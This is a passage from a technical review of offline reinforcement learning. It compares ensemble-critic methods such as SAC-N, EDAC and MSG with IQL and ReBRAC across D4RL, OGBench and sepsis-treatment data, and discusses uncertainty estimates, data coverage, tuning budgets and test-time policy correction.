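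To isolate the effect of the targets, MSG's developers changed two lines of its code so that all critics shared one target, either their average estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation or their minimum estimate. Both versions failed completely on AntMaze, with 4 critics and with 64. They used only two random seeds per setting, compared with five for MSG, but a total failure is hard to attribute to chance. We can't tell from the scores whether the shared estimates were too high or too low. The arithmetic above makes excess caution a plausible cause, since AntMaze has a single reward at the end of a long route, and a penalty that accumulates in full at each step could outweigh it.

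The locomotion results are less clear. With four critics, using the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation as a shared target did worse than using a single critic. The main text describes the shared minimum as "on par" with MSG, but an appendix reports that it did much worse than MSG and only matched a single critic. Increasing the ensemble to 64 critics made the shared minimum much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets but hardly changed MSG's results.

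### Why more critics helped SAC-N

That last result seems to contradict An and colleagues, who also used a shared minimum but needed hundreds of critics to succeed on hopper. Nobody has run the two set-ups side by side, but their differences may explain the conflicting results.

An and colleagues used no other penalty and chose the number of critics for each task, whereas the shared-minimum version of MSG had a fixed number and could also use the CQL term. Adding critics to CQL itself also lowered its score on hopper-medium, while 50 ordinary critics without a CQL term failed almost completely there. On hopper, 64 critics may therefore be too many to combine with a CQL penalty but still not enough to work without it.

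The size of the penalty also matters. By the formula in the previous section, SAC-N, which takes the minimum over its critics, would need roughly 19,000 of them to subtract four standard deviations, the smaller of MSG's two settings. MSG sets the multiple directly, which may be why using more than four critics did not improve its locomotion results. The comparison is rough because SAC-N subtracts its penalty at every backup, while MSG does so only in the actor's objective.

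An and colleagues' results show that a shared minimum can work well on locomotion tasks, where rewards arrive at every step, if the ensemble is tuned to the task, but not that the critics' disagreement correctly measures epistemic uncertainty. The AntMaze ablation is the strongest evidence that independent targets matter, but it comes from one research group and one code base.

### Errors that independent targets leave in place

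Independent targets guarantee a value below the critics' average, which does not help if the average is far too high. In the theorem, the average with independent targets is BCr, which depends on the logged data and on how the architecture generalises. All the critics share the same data and architecture.

Suppose that the log contains the actions 0 and 1, worth 0 and 5, and that each critic is a straight line. Only one line fits both points, so every critic that fits them gives action 2 a score of 10, whatever its starting weights. If action 2 takes the robot over an edge and is worth −20, a thousand independently trained critics will all overestimate it by 30 points, and the standard deviation of their scores will be zero. Neural networks can disagree more because they are more flexible, but they also continue trends in the data, and nothing ensures that their disagreement is as large as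 their error.

Ghasemipour and colleagues accept this limit. They found that MSG could need its CQL term on narrow datasets, such as those with only expert behaviour, and on hopper and walker2d, where small deviations can have large consequences. For the narrow datasets, they explain that an ensemble can't predict the value of bad actions if the dataset contains none. The CQL term lowers the scores of the policy's actions even when the critics agree about them.

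Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, provide a more direct test of the critics' disagreement on narrow data. They trained TD3-N, a method modelled on SAC-N, with ten critics, and separately trained a behaviour-cloning policy. When the agent acts, it compares the two proposed actions. It takes TD3-N's action only if

median Q(s, a_TD3-N) − f × σ ≥ median Q(s, a_BC)

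where σ is the standard deviation of the critics' scores for TD3-N's action, and f is larger for datasets whose trajectories all earn similar returns. Otherwise it takes the cloned action.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | TD3-N | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| walker2d-expert | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
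| hopper-expert | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 87.3 | 0 | 94.0 |
| antmaze-large-play | 0 | 0 | 41.0 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 0 | 0 | 49.7 |

TD3-N did well on the varied replay data and badly on expert data. On hopper-expert, a rule that detected TD3-N's bad actions would have switched to the clone and scored around 110. Switching scored only 37.8, so in many states the critics must have given the bad actions high values with too little disagreement to trigger the switch. Neggatu and colleagues saw the same problem during training and say the narrow data made the ensemble overconfident outside that data.

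Switching worked much better on walker2d-expert, but some of the protection came from a simple measure of how varied the logged returns are, which involves no critic. When f was fixed at half its maximum instead of set from this measure, the score fell from 105.4 to 80.9.

On AntMaze, the critics' disagreement was useful even though training with it had failed. In the large mazes, neither policy ever reached the goal alone, but switching between them succeeded in 41% and 50% of runs. However, Neggatu and colleagues had to measure variety by trajectory length there, because the returns are uninformative, and they retuned the formula for f to match. A plausible explanation is that the critics' disagreement often identified risky actions, but penalizing the targets for it ruined the policy trained on them.

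### Cheaper ensembles

Training a separate network for each critic takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to build many critics into one network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three such designs in MSG. A multi-head network shares every layer except the last, which produces one score per critic. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes several copies of the input and returns a score for each. A batch ensemble shares its weight matrices, but each critic rescales them with its own vectors.

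| Design, 64 critics | Training speed relative to one critic |
|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.11 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.29 |
| MIMO | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | 0.88 |

With four critics, these designs were competitive on locomotion, and the batch ensemble did best. On AntMaze, all three were unreliable and failed in most settings. This is consistent with shared layers producing shared errors, since critics that use the same features tend to extrapolate in the same way.

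In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026) agree that multi-head ensembles often lack diversity, and note reports that MIMO networks struggle to fit more than two members. Like a batch ensemble, their critic combines shared weights with two small vectors per member in each layer. They say it measures uncertainty as well as a full ensemble with nearly the same computation as a single network, and report state-of-the-art results on D4RL. All its members still learn from one shared minimum. The method also trains the policy to imitate the data by making logged actions more likely, which Nguyen and colleagues say is particularly effective on expert data and other datasets with low coverage. The imitation therefore helps on the kind of data where disagreement between members is least trustworthy.

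*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) scores 25 possible treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its critics learn state values as IQL does, from logged treatments only, and each critic has two output heads on a shared encoder. That encoder therefore extrapolates the scores of rarely given treatments. The paper uses the gap between the heads to help rank treatments, but warns that the gap is neither a calibrated measure of uncertainty nor the probability that a treatment is safe.

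### Alternatives to the minimum

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already replaced the minimum in the critics' targets with a penalty proportional to their standard deviation. It tunes separate multiples for logged and unseen actions, and reports better value estimates than with a single fixed multiple. It keeps the minimum for the actor, which worked best in the ablation. The plain average also did reasonably well there, since most of the pessimism had by then entered through the critics.

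The critics' disagreement has no natural unit, so the same penalty multiple can have very different effects on different tasks. Upadhyay tested UNIQ, an IQL variant that penalises disagreement between value networks. In single-seed runs, a multiple of 1 lowered the score from 82.5 without the penalty to 77.4 on walker2d-medium, and from 58.1 to 13.7 on hopper-medium-replay. Even with a multiple chosen for each task, UNIQ's average over nine locomotion datasets was 7.7 points below the 92.9 that Upadhyay lists for EDAC.

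Chenreddy and Delage instead change the shape of the set of plausible values to an ellipsoid. This helped most when data were scarce. On RiverSwim, a problem with few states, SAC-N scored 47 and the ellipsoid method scored 60 with ten logged transitions per state. With a thousand per state, they scored 99 and 100.

They also replaced the ensemble with an epinet, a single network that takes a random vector as an extra input and returns a different set of scores for each vector. They can calculate the ellipsoid from this network without drawing samples. On LunarLander, the epinet took 0.10 seconds per training epoch, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N, and scored higher at every dataset size. Over five Atari games it averaged 64.0, against 52.2 for SAC-N and 63.8 for both IQL and CQL. The scale of the Atari scores is unclear, since the table gives them as average returns but lists values around 80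 for Pong, where the highest possible score is 21. The advantage over SAC-N was consistent across the games, but the lead over IQL and CQL is too small to be meaningful with three seeds.

Both versions keep a shared target, so the objection of Ghasemipour and colleagues still applies. Chenreddy and Delage also point out in a footnote that the loss is lowest when all the sampled critics output the same value, because every critic regresses on the same number. The plausible set then shrinks to a point. To prevent this, Chenreddy and Delage rely on measures such as early stopping or a fixed random component in the network, so the width of the set depends on these choices as well as on the data.

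Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, measure the disagreement of independent critics without training an ensemble. They fix a network g with random weights and invent a reward for which g is the correct value function:

g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′)

A second network, u, then learns values from this invented reward, bootstrapping from its own estimates. It can recover g if the log covers everything the policy will do. If the policy later takes an unlogged action, the data don't determine the values, and u stays different from g even in the well-covered states that lead to that action. The squared difference between u and g therefore includes uncertainty about later steps, which the spread of critics with a shared target leaves out.

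For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that half the squared difference equals, on average, the variance of independently trained critics. They tested the method on a grid world where an agent must open a door of a given colour. The logged policy was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before each run, the agent could reject the tasks it was most uncertain about. On the largest grids, the average return was 3.39 with random rejection, 4.64 with an ensemble of three, 6.53 with an ensemble of 35 and 6.72 with the new method.

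This is good evidence that the variance of independent critics can identify tasks the data do not support, and that a single model can estimate that variance with little computation. Zanger and colleagues used the estimate only to reject tasks, and did not train a policy against it. Maximising a penalised score pushes a policy towards actions whose uncertainty is underestimated, which is a harder test of the estimate than choosing among a few doors. Because the method reproduces the variance of an ensemble, its uncertainty estimate should also be low wherever the ensemble's critics would agree on a wrong value.

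## Which kinds of data each method can handle, and how much depends on tuning

The ensemble failures on expert data and in AntMaze were observed in several code bases with different settings. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) ran ten offline algorithms through one library on the same D4RL datasets, keeping the original papers' settings where possible. A 2023 revision added ReBRAC, the method from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

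ReBRAC extends TD3+BC by penalising distance from the log twice. The actor maximises Q(s,π(s)) − c₁‖π(s) − a‖², where a is the logged action. The critic's target is

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − c₂‖a′ − â′‖²]

where a′ is the policy's next action, â′ is the logged one, and Q is the lower of two critics' scores. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger batches and layer normalisation.

The table gives the average score of the final policies, with the best checkpoint of each run in brackets.

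| Tasks | Behaviour cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 50.4 (70.2) | 81.6 (86.3) | 89.7 (93.0) | 83.5 (95.6) | 92.9 (96.4) |
| Maze2d (3) | 1.1 (18.7) | 46.2 (112.0) | 96.8 (170.0) | 141.3 (151.5) | 82.6 (162.3) |
| AntMaze (6) | 17.2 (24.0) | 57.2 (72.0) | 78.4 (86.7) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (7.1) |
| Adroit (12) | 48.2 (58.9) | 53.4 (62.6) | 59.4 (69.7) | 12.4 (27.5) | 18.8 (33.9) |

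EDAC is best on locomotion and SAC-N on Maze2d, where a ball rolls through a flat maze. Both score zero in AntMaze and do much worse than plain imitation with the Adroit hand. IQL is never the best, but it never does this badly either. ReBRAC beats IQL on all four, although its penalty weights are tuned for each dataset.

### Narrow data and varied data

CORL's locomotion average leaves out the random and expert datasets, the two extremes. Jackson and colleagues included both when they checked their own reimplementations. The rows below show their scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

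| Data | Behaviour cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2.7 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 24.6 | 13.8 |
| medium-replay | 28.7 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| medium | 54.0 | 65.7 | 83.9 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| medium-expert | 73.7 | 104.2 | 108.0 | 102.9 | 108.5 |
| expert | 103.7 | 104.8 | 109.0 | 65.3 | 28.7 |

On random data, SAC-N scores three times as high as IQL, which can only reweight the dataset's actions, nearly all of which are bad. On expert data, imitation is enough, and the ensembles fall far behind. EDAC scored 2.3 on halfcheetah-expert and 4.9 on hopper-expert. An and colleagues had reported 106.8 and 110.1 on the same datasets, so ensembles can succeed on expert data, but the result is fragile. For walker2d-expert, An and colleagues used 100 critics with SAC-N, five times as many as for the other Walker2d datasets.

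Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, put the role of coverage into a formula. Their coefficient C\* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often the optimal policy visits a pair and how often the log contains it. Data from the optimal policy itself have C\* = 1, and a log that rarely shows good behaviour has a large C\*. For tasks whose total return is at most 1, the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most of the order of

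- (C\* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N for behaviour cloning
- √(C\*|S|H/N) + C\*|S|H/N for a pessimistic method

Here |S| is the number of states, N is the number of transitions and H = 1/(1 − γ). Both expressions leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 states, a million transitions and γ = 0.99, they give the following values.

| C\* | Cloning | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
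| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 10 | no guarantee | 0.42 |
| 100 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

More data shrinks every term except (C\* − 1)H/2, which is the return lost by copying a flawed demonstrator. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect demonstrations, no method can improve on cloning's guarantee by more than logarithmic factors. The pessimistic method in the theorem counts how often each state-action pair occurs and penalises rare ones. SAC-N doesn't use such counts, and it did far worse on expert data than one would expect from the second column.

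Broad data coverage can make safeguards unnecessary. Kang and colleagues compared D4RL with RL Unplugged, which samples logs from the whole training history of online agents. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, SAC with its usual two critics scored a total of 91, while IQL scored 690. On six RL Unplugged tasks, SAC totalled 3,090 and IQL 3,077, while a tuned version of CQL reached only 2,077. A log of an agent's full training contains many mistakes whose values would otherwise have to be extrapolated by the critic.

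### Explanations for the zero in AntMaze

SAC-N and EDAC fail on AntMaze, which combines a late reward, narrow data, the need to stitch trajectories together and a robot with eight motors. Several results show that none of these alone explains the failure.

The failure on AntMaze may come from the combination of a late reward and a body that is hard to control. The number of motors does not explain it, since Nikulin and colleagues ran SAC-N and EDAC on ant-medium, where a similar four-legged robot earns a reward at every step, and they scored 121.5 and 120.4. That task has 119 state and action dimensions in total. Stitching and sparse rewards do not explain the failure either, because SAC-N has the best final score on Maze2d, which also rewards only the neighbourhood of the goal and whose logs also contain journeys to other places. However, the ball in Maze2d is much easier to steer, and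 its state consists of only a position and a velocity.

Some ensemble methods succeed in the same mazes, so the ensemble itself is not the obstacle. One is MSG, which gives each critic an independent target. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) lists scores of 76.3 and 69.3 in the two medium mazes for RORL, another ensemble method, but reports failing to get SAC-N or EDAC above zero. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested several algorithms with ten critics each. One of them, AWAC, trains its policy by weighted imitation but its critics on the policy's own actions. It scored about 79 in both medium mazes, compared with 0 in CORL. The two AWAC results also differ in network design and dataset version, so they do not isolate the effect of the ensemble.

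The shared target is the best-tested explanation, because changing only the targets in MSG's code turned success into complete failure. Nobody has published a test of the reverse change in SAC-N or EDAC. A missing imitation term is a less likely cause, since MSG needed none in one of the large mazes, and TD3+BC scored 0.3 or less in CORL's medium and large mazes despite having one.

The reason shared targets fail on AntMaze is still conjecture, but with its rewards, a little excess caution could be enough to cause the failure. Tarasov and colleagues subtract 1 from every AntMaze reward, so each step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the goal. At γ = 0.99, never arriving is worth −100 and arriving after 200 steps is worth −86.6, a difference of 13.4. If taking the minimum over the critics subtracts an extra 0.16 at each step of the route, the discounted penalties add up to 13.9,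 and the route looks worse than staying where the critics agree. Testing this would require recording the critics' values along successful routes during training.

EDAC also learned something despite its score of zero. In the smallest maze, its best checkpoints reached the goal in 42.5% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points across seeds, so at least some training runs found a working policy and then lost it.

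Larger mazes are hard for the other methods too. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) adds two "ultra" mazes, where IQL scored 13.3 and 14.2, ReBRAC 22.4 and 0.8, and MSG about 1 in both. SAC-N and EDAC stayed at zero. PARS, the method the paper introduces, reached 66.4 and 51.4.

### Final policies, best checkpoints and the original papers

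EDAC scored 52.1 on pen-human in the original paper but only 5.1 in CORL. Both used version 1 of the dataset, so a change in the data does not explain the gap, but the training differed in several ways.

| | An and colleagues | CORL |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 200,000 | 3 million |
| Critics | 20 | not listed for Adroit |
| Diversity weight η | 1,000 | 1, the default |
| Rewards | normalised | no normalisation listed |

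An and colleagues also borrowed a change from CQL, setting targets with the highest value among several sampled next actions. Early stopping explains part of the gap, since CORL's best checkpoints averaged 35.8, but that is still 16 points short, so the other differences probably matter too. Even behaviour cloning, the simplest baseline and one with no critic, scored 25.8 in one paper and 71.0 in the other, so it is unsafe to compare Adroit scores across papers.

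An and colleagues suggest that the dataset's small size may partly explain SAC-N's weak result on pen-human. CORL's results on larger datasets only partly fit this explanation. EDAC scored 106.3 on door-expert but −0.1 on door-human. Both tasks use the same hand and motors, so the number of action dimensions cannot explain its failure on the human data. But EDAC also scored −1.6 on pen-expert, where behavior cloning scored 109.7, and a lack of data is unlikely to explain that.

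The bracketed scores in the first table measure what a method could achieve if someone knew when to stop training. On hopper-medium, SAC-N scores 40.8 with its final policies and 101.8 with its best checkpoints. However, finding the best checkpoint requires a simulator. CORL tested each IQL run on Adroit 200 times with ten episodes per test, or 2,000 episodes in total. Picking the highest of 200 noisy averages also overstates the policy's true performance. The final score is therefore the better guide for anyone who cannot run trials.

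### Choosing the caution settings

IQL's conservatism depends on τ and β, SAC-N's on the number of critics N, and EDAC's on N and η. Researchers usually choose these settings by running the trained policies in the environment and keeping the settings that perform best, although offline learning is meant to avoid such trials.

An and colleagues tried three ensemble sizes and three values of η for EDAC on the locomotion tasks. The best η was between 0 and 5 on locomotion and between 10 and 1,000 on Adroit, so a value tuned on one group of tasks can be wrong by a factor of several hundred on another.

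IQL's useful range is narrower, but IQL is still sensitive to some changes. Kang and colleagues altered its official configuration one choice at a time on locomotion. Besides a high τ, three changes each reduced the total return by between 14% and 17%: lowering the policy learning rate, leaving the rewards unnormalised, and training the policy after the value functions instead of alongside them. The last result is surprising because the policy does not influence IQL's values. Kang and colleagues do not explain this result. Normalising the rewards helped IQL but lowered the scores of CQL and another method by about 8%.

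CORL also gives IQL different settings on different datasets. On hopper-medium-expert it uses τ = 0.5, which makes the expectile the mean, so the critic estimates the value of the logged behaviour. CORL reports a score of 107.4 for IQL with this setting. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) searched over three values each of τ, β, the learning rate and the batch size, and selected among the 81 combinations using performance on training and validation tasks.

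*ReBRAC-v2* (2026) is unusually open about using the environment to choose penalty weights. It tried 16 pairs of weights on newer tasks, and the chosen values of one weight ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01. The paper calls this "environment-assisted benchmark model selection" and distinguishes it from fully offline selection.

### Counting the trial runs

Jackson and colleagues propose a five-step test that reports a method's score together with the number of trial episodes used to tune it. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting, and these ranges must stay the same for every dataset.

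1. Draw 20 combinations of settings from the range and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and treat them as the arms of a bandit, a procedure that divides a limited number of trials among competing options.
4. At each pull, choose the policy with the highest average so far plus a bonus for having had few trials, and reveal one of its stored returns.
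5. After each pull, take the policy that currently looks best and record its true average return.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat 500 times, which gives a curve of expected performance against the number of trials. The left end, after a single pull, shows how well a randomly chosen setting performs. The right end shows how well the best of eight settings performs, which is closer to what most papers report.

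Running extra trial episodes can temporarily make the choice of policy worse. Suppose one policy always returns 90, and three erratic policies each return 100 in half of their episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 70. If the steady policy and one erratic policy are each tried for one episode, the erratic one looks better half the time. If all four are tried once, at least one erratic policy looks better than the steady one seven times out of eight. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor" policies among ReBRAC's runs on hopper-medium, where some policies with a lower average return had a higher return in their best episode.

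Across nine datasets from locomotion, Adroit, Kitchen, Maze2d and AntMaze, ReBRAC had the top score at one or more budgets on five of the datasets, and IQL did on four. Jackson and colleagues recommend these two methods as baselines for future work. They plot curves for SAC-N and EDAC but do not rank them against IQL at small and large budgets in the text. The clearest conclusion is that neither ensemble method stood out.

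The sampling ranges would put EDAC at a disadvantage even if its algorithm were sound. IQL draws τ from 0.5 to 0.9 and β from 0.5 to 10, which covers the values that worked in the original paper. EDAC draws η from 0 to 1,000. If the draws are uniform, only one in 200 is 5 or less, the range that An and colleagues used for locomotion, and a set of 20 policies has about a 10% chance of containing one. A practitioner who knew the task would search a smaller range, but without trial runs on a similar task there is no obvious way to choose that range, so the handicap reflects a real drawback of EDAC. SAC-N's range of 5 to 200 critics, on the other hand, excludes the 500 that An and colleagues used on hopper-medium.

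### Newer benchmarks

OGBench is a newer collection of simulated tasks, with larger mazes, a humanoid walker, and robot arms that move cubes or solve puzzles. IQL looks much weaker on OGBench than on D4RL. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) lists four tasks in which an arm rearranges two cubes.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FQL | 61 | 36 | 22 | 5 |
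| Value Flows | 97 | 76 | 73 | 30 |

FQL trains a flow model to imitate the data and a second policy to raise the critic's score while staying close to the imitation. Value Flows models the whole distribution of returns. IQL's scores depend on both its values and its Gaussian policy, so they don't show which one fails. The policy may fail when there are several ways to grasp a cube, because it averages logged actions. The comparison covers eight methods but leaves out SAC-N and EDAC, so it doesn't test whether a large ensemble would do better.

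*RM-VLM* (2026) trained IQL and FQL on another group of OGBench tasks, using rewards that a vision-language model had assigned. IQL did better than FQL on both cube tasks, but FQL succeeded in 92% of attempts at a task called Close+Lock, compared with 53% for IQL.

Tuning also affects these rankings. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) reran ReBRAC with a larger discount factor. ReBRAC's average rose from a published 81 to 95.9 over five large AntMaze tasks, and from 2 to 12.9 over five large humanoid mazes. FQL gained less, rising from 79 to 88.1 and from 4 to 6.5, so ReBRAC's lead in the AntMaze tasks grew from two points to almost eight. New papers often copy older baseline scores instead of retuning the baselines. For example, *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) takes its IQL and ReBRAC results from an earlier study with an extensive search.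 *Retimed Bellman Flows* also copies its IQL scores, but reports the best checkpoint of each run for its own method.

### Sepsis treatment, where trial runs are impossible

A hospital cannot try 20 treatment policies on patients and keep the best. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) applied a modified IQL to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

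Wanjari's method, Geo-IQL, changes only the reward. It represents each logged state and action as a point and measures the average distance to the ten nearest points in the log. The 30% of points with the smallest distances receive no penalty. For the others, the reward becomes

r′ = r − λ × U

where U is the excess distance divided by a measure of its typical spread, and λ grows with U from half to twice a base value. The algorithm computes the penalties once, before training, and the rest of IQL stays the same.

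This penalty lowers the value of unusual logged cases. Wanjari describes it as a penalty on unseen actions, but IQL trains only on logged actions and the stored penalties cover only those, so a treatment that nobody gave is never penalized. The accompanying proof concerns a different quantity, the distance from a state-action pair to the nearest logged pair, which is zero for every pair the algorithm trains on.

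On hopper-medium-replay, Geo-IQL scored 98.9 and Wanjari's run of plain IQL scored 80.1. Wanjari built both on the CORL library, whose developers report 97.4 for plain IQL on that dataset, so most of the apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

The sepsis results have no simulator behind them, and Wanjari judges the policies by measures computed from the records.

| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
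|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all decisions | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Average Q of the policy's action minus Q of the clinician's | −0.017 | +0.014 |

Wanjari reads the positive difference in Q as an improvement on the clinicians. But each policy's own critic supplies the Q-values, so a critic that overrates a treatment will also overrate the policy that chooses it. The two critics also learned from different rewards, and Geo-IQL could get higher Q-values just by avoiding the penalties for unusual cases. Agreement with clinicians doesn't depend on the critic, but it measures imitation. The figure for the last steps combines patients who survived with patients who died, and the final treatments of those who died may not be worth copying. None of the measures estimates survival under the new policy.

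Estimating a policy's return from a log that a different policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. One standard method, which *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes, is weighted importance sampling. It averages the logged returns, giving each patient's trajectory the weight

w = Π π(a|s) / π_β(a|s)

where the product runs over all treatment decisions, and divides by the sum of the weights. This needs no critic, but it needs clinicians who happened to follow the new policy. If a policy always takes one fixed action per state and matches 64% of decisions independently, it matches all of a ten-decision course for about 1.2% of patients. Out of 1,000 patients, 12 would determine the estimate. Treatments missing from the log contribute nothing at all.

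A second critic, trained only to evaluate the policy, would use every record, but it must also extrapolate the value of rare treatments, as the first one did. Testing on held-out patients does not remove this problem, because their clinicians avoided the same treatments. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) instead compares sepsis policies by simulated returns from held-out patients' initial states. A random policy scored −8.27, well below the clinicians and all the learned policies, so the simulation can distinguish a very bad policy from the others. Whether it can rank good policies depends on how well it predicts responses to treatments that real patients rarely received.

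The records may also be wrong about which treatment a patient received. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) lists delayed charting, documentation mistakes and administrative coding as causes of these errors in the MIMIC-III sepsis data. Standard off-policy evaluation and the critic then both attribute the outcome to the wrong action, because the critic is trained on the same records.

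## Why neither method protects the policy in unfamiliar states

A policy can fail even when its records are accurate and its caution settings suit the task, because it encounters states in deployment that are not in the log. IQL and the ensemble methods train the policy only in logged states, where they influence which actions it prefers.

### How a small error leads out of the log

Suppose a vehicle should follow the centre line of a lane, and the log comes from a driver who never strayed more than 0.1 metres from it. At each step the driver corrected a fifth of the deviation x, so the logged action is −0.2x. A policy trained on this log makes the same correction with a small constant error e, so each step changes the deviation from x to 0.8x + e.

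With e = 0.01, a vehicle that starts on the line settles 0.05 metres away from it, well within the logged range. With e = 0.03, it leaves that range after five steps, and what happens then depends on how the network extrapolates. If the correction keeps growing in proportion to the deviation, the vehicle settles 0.15 metres from the line. If the output stays at its value at the edge of the data, the vehicle drifts outwards by 0.01 metres per step and is half a metre off the line 40 steps later. Both networks fit the log equally well, because they give the same actions in every state it contains.

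IQL's policy imitates logged actions, so beyond 0.1 metres it extrapolates from them. Levine and colleagues show how an imitator's mistakes accumulate, and they intended this result as a warning for offline reinforcement learning too. IQL's last step is close enough to behavioural cloning for the result to apply.

EDAC's actor also trains only in logged states. Its critics might disagree strongly about every action at 0.3 metres, but the actor never trains on the resulting penalty because it is not updated there. Bootstrapping does not carry the penalty back to logged states either, since targets use only logged next states. At deployment, the actor runs without the critics. Using them then would help only if they disagreed less about the actions that lead back to the line.

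### Policy error on logged and self-visited states

To measure how much unfamiliar states matter in practice, Park and colleagues calculated the mean squared distance between the policy's action and an expert's in three sets of states: those in the 95% of logged trajectories used for training, those in the held-out 5%, and those the policy visited when it ran. The held-out states come from the same behaviour as the training states, but the states the policy visits can lie anywhere. For the mazes, they trained the expert from starting points all over the maze so that its actions would be a reasonable reference even in unusual places.

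In an experiment on two AntMaze tasks, one Kitchen task and three Adroit tasks, IQL trained offline and then continued learning online. In many of these tasks, the error on states the policy itself visited fell, while the errors on training and held-out states stayed flat. The error on self-visited states was also the best predictor of return.

Park and colleagues infer that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as the logged states allow. The flat curves show only that IQL's return improved without its policy moving closer to the expert's in logged states. An error can stay flat while still being large. The error in states the policy itself visits can also fall either because the policy acts better in the same states or because it starts visiting states where it already acted well.

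Distance from an expert's action is a rough measure of a policy's quality. In the earlier steering example, a policy that chooses −1 where the expert chooses +1 has a squared error of 4 but loses no return. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest scoring actions by their optimal Q-value instead. They measured only IQL, so the argument about SAC-N and EDAC relies on how their actors are trained.

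A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of unfamiliar states because it involves no online learning. Park and colleagues trained a goal-reaching behaviour-cloning policy in a large AntMaze twice on the same data. One version received the robot's position as two coordinates, and the other received each coordinate as 32 smooth step functions, which contain the same information. The two versions had nearly identical errors on both training and held-out states, but the second had a lower error on the states it visited itself and performed substantially better. Two policies can therefore look equally good on any test that uses logged states and still perform very differently when deployed.

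### Broader data

The most direct remedy is to log more of the states that the policy might reach. Park and colleagues collected datasets from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions, and trained IQL on each. Noise makes the logged actions worse but spreads the data over more states. On a goal-reaching version of the large AntMaze and on pen-twirling, performance generally improved as the data covered more states. In the lane example, noise would push the driver off the line, so the data would show how to get back. Park and colleagues recommend prioritizing broad state coverage over expert actions when collecting data, particularly around the states that a good policy will visit.

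That qualification matters because broader data can also do harm. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* added data from other tasks to datasets on which IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC had worked well. All three did worse, even though the original data remained and their settings were retuned for each comparison. On a simulated humanoid, each lost more than half of its score. TD3 without any offline safeguard improved with the same added data.

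The two findings concern data that is broad in different ways. A noisy expert still pursues the right goal, so its extra states come with roughly the right actions. Data from another task may show the robot in useful states while it does something irrelevant, and a method that imitates logged actions then has to pick out the relevant ones. That would explain why the unrestrained method gained, but it does not show which part of each safeguard caused the loss in performance.

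### Following the critic's gradient at test time

Park and colleagues also tried to correct the policy while it runs, without new data. Their simpler method, on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), takes the action a that the policy proposes and replaces it with

a + b∇_a Q(s,a)

where b is a step size and Q is the finished, frozen critic. The action moves a little in the direction in which its score rises fastest. The other method, test-time training (TTT), changes the policy itself. It maximises the average of

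Q(s, μ(s)) − w × KL(π_off ‖ π)

over logged states and the states visited during deployment, where μ(s) is the policy's mean action, π_off is the original offline policy and w sets how strongly the new policy must resemble it. Across eight tasks, both methods often beat plain IQL, and also beat choosing the best of several sampled actions, in many cases by a wide margin.

These corrections rely on the critic's scores for unseen actions, which IQL keeps out of training, and here the states may be missing from the log too. Following those scores often helps, so the critic's extrapolation must contain useful information, at least close to the data.

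A small step also works with a much less accurate critic than a search for the best action does. Suppose an action's true value is −(a − 1)², the critic estimates it as −(a − 0.9)², and the policy proposes 0.6. One gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the action to 0.66 and raises its true value from −0.16 to about −0.12. The step helps because the critic's slope has the right sign at 0.6, even though its peak is misplaced. A search over all actions depends on the critic's estimates everywhere, so it could end at a false peak far from the data. Freezing the critic gives further protection, because an overrated action may spoil one run but never enters a training target.

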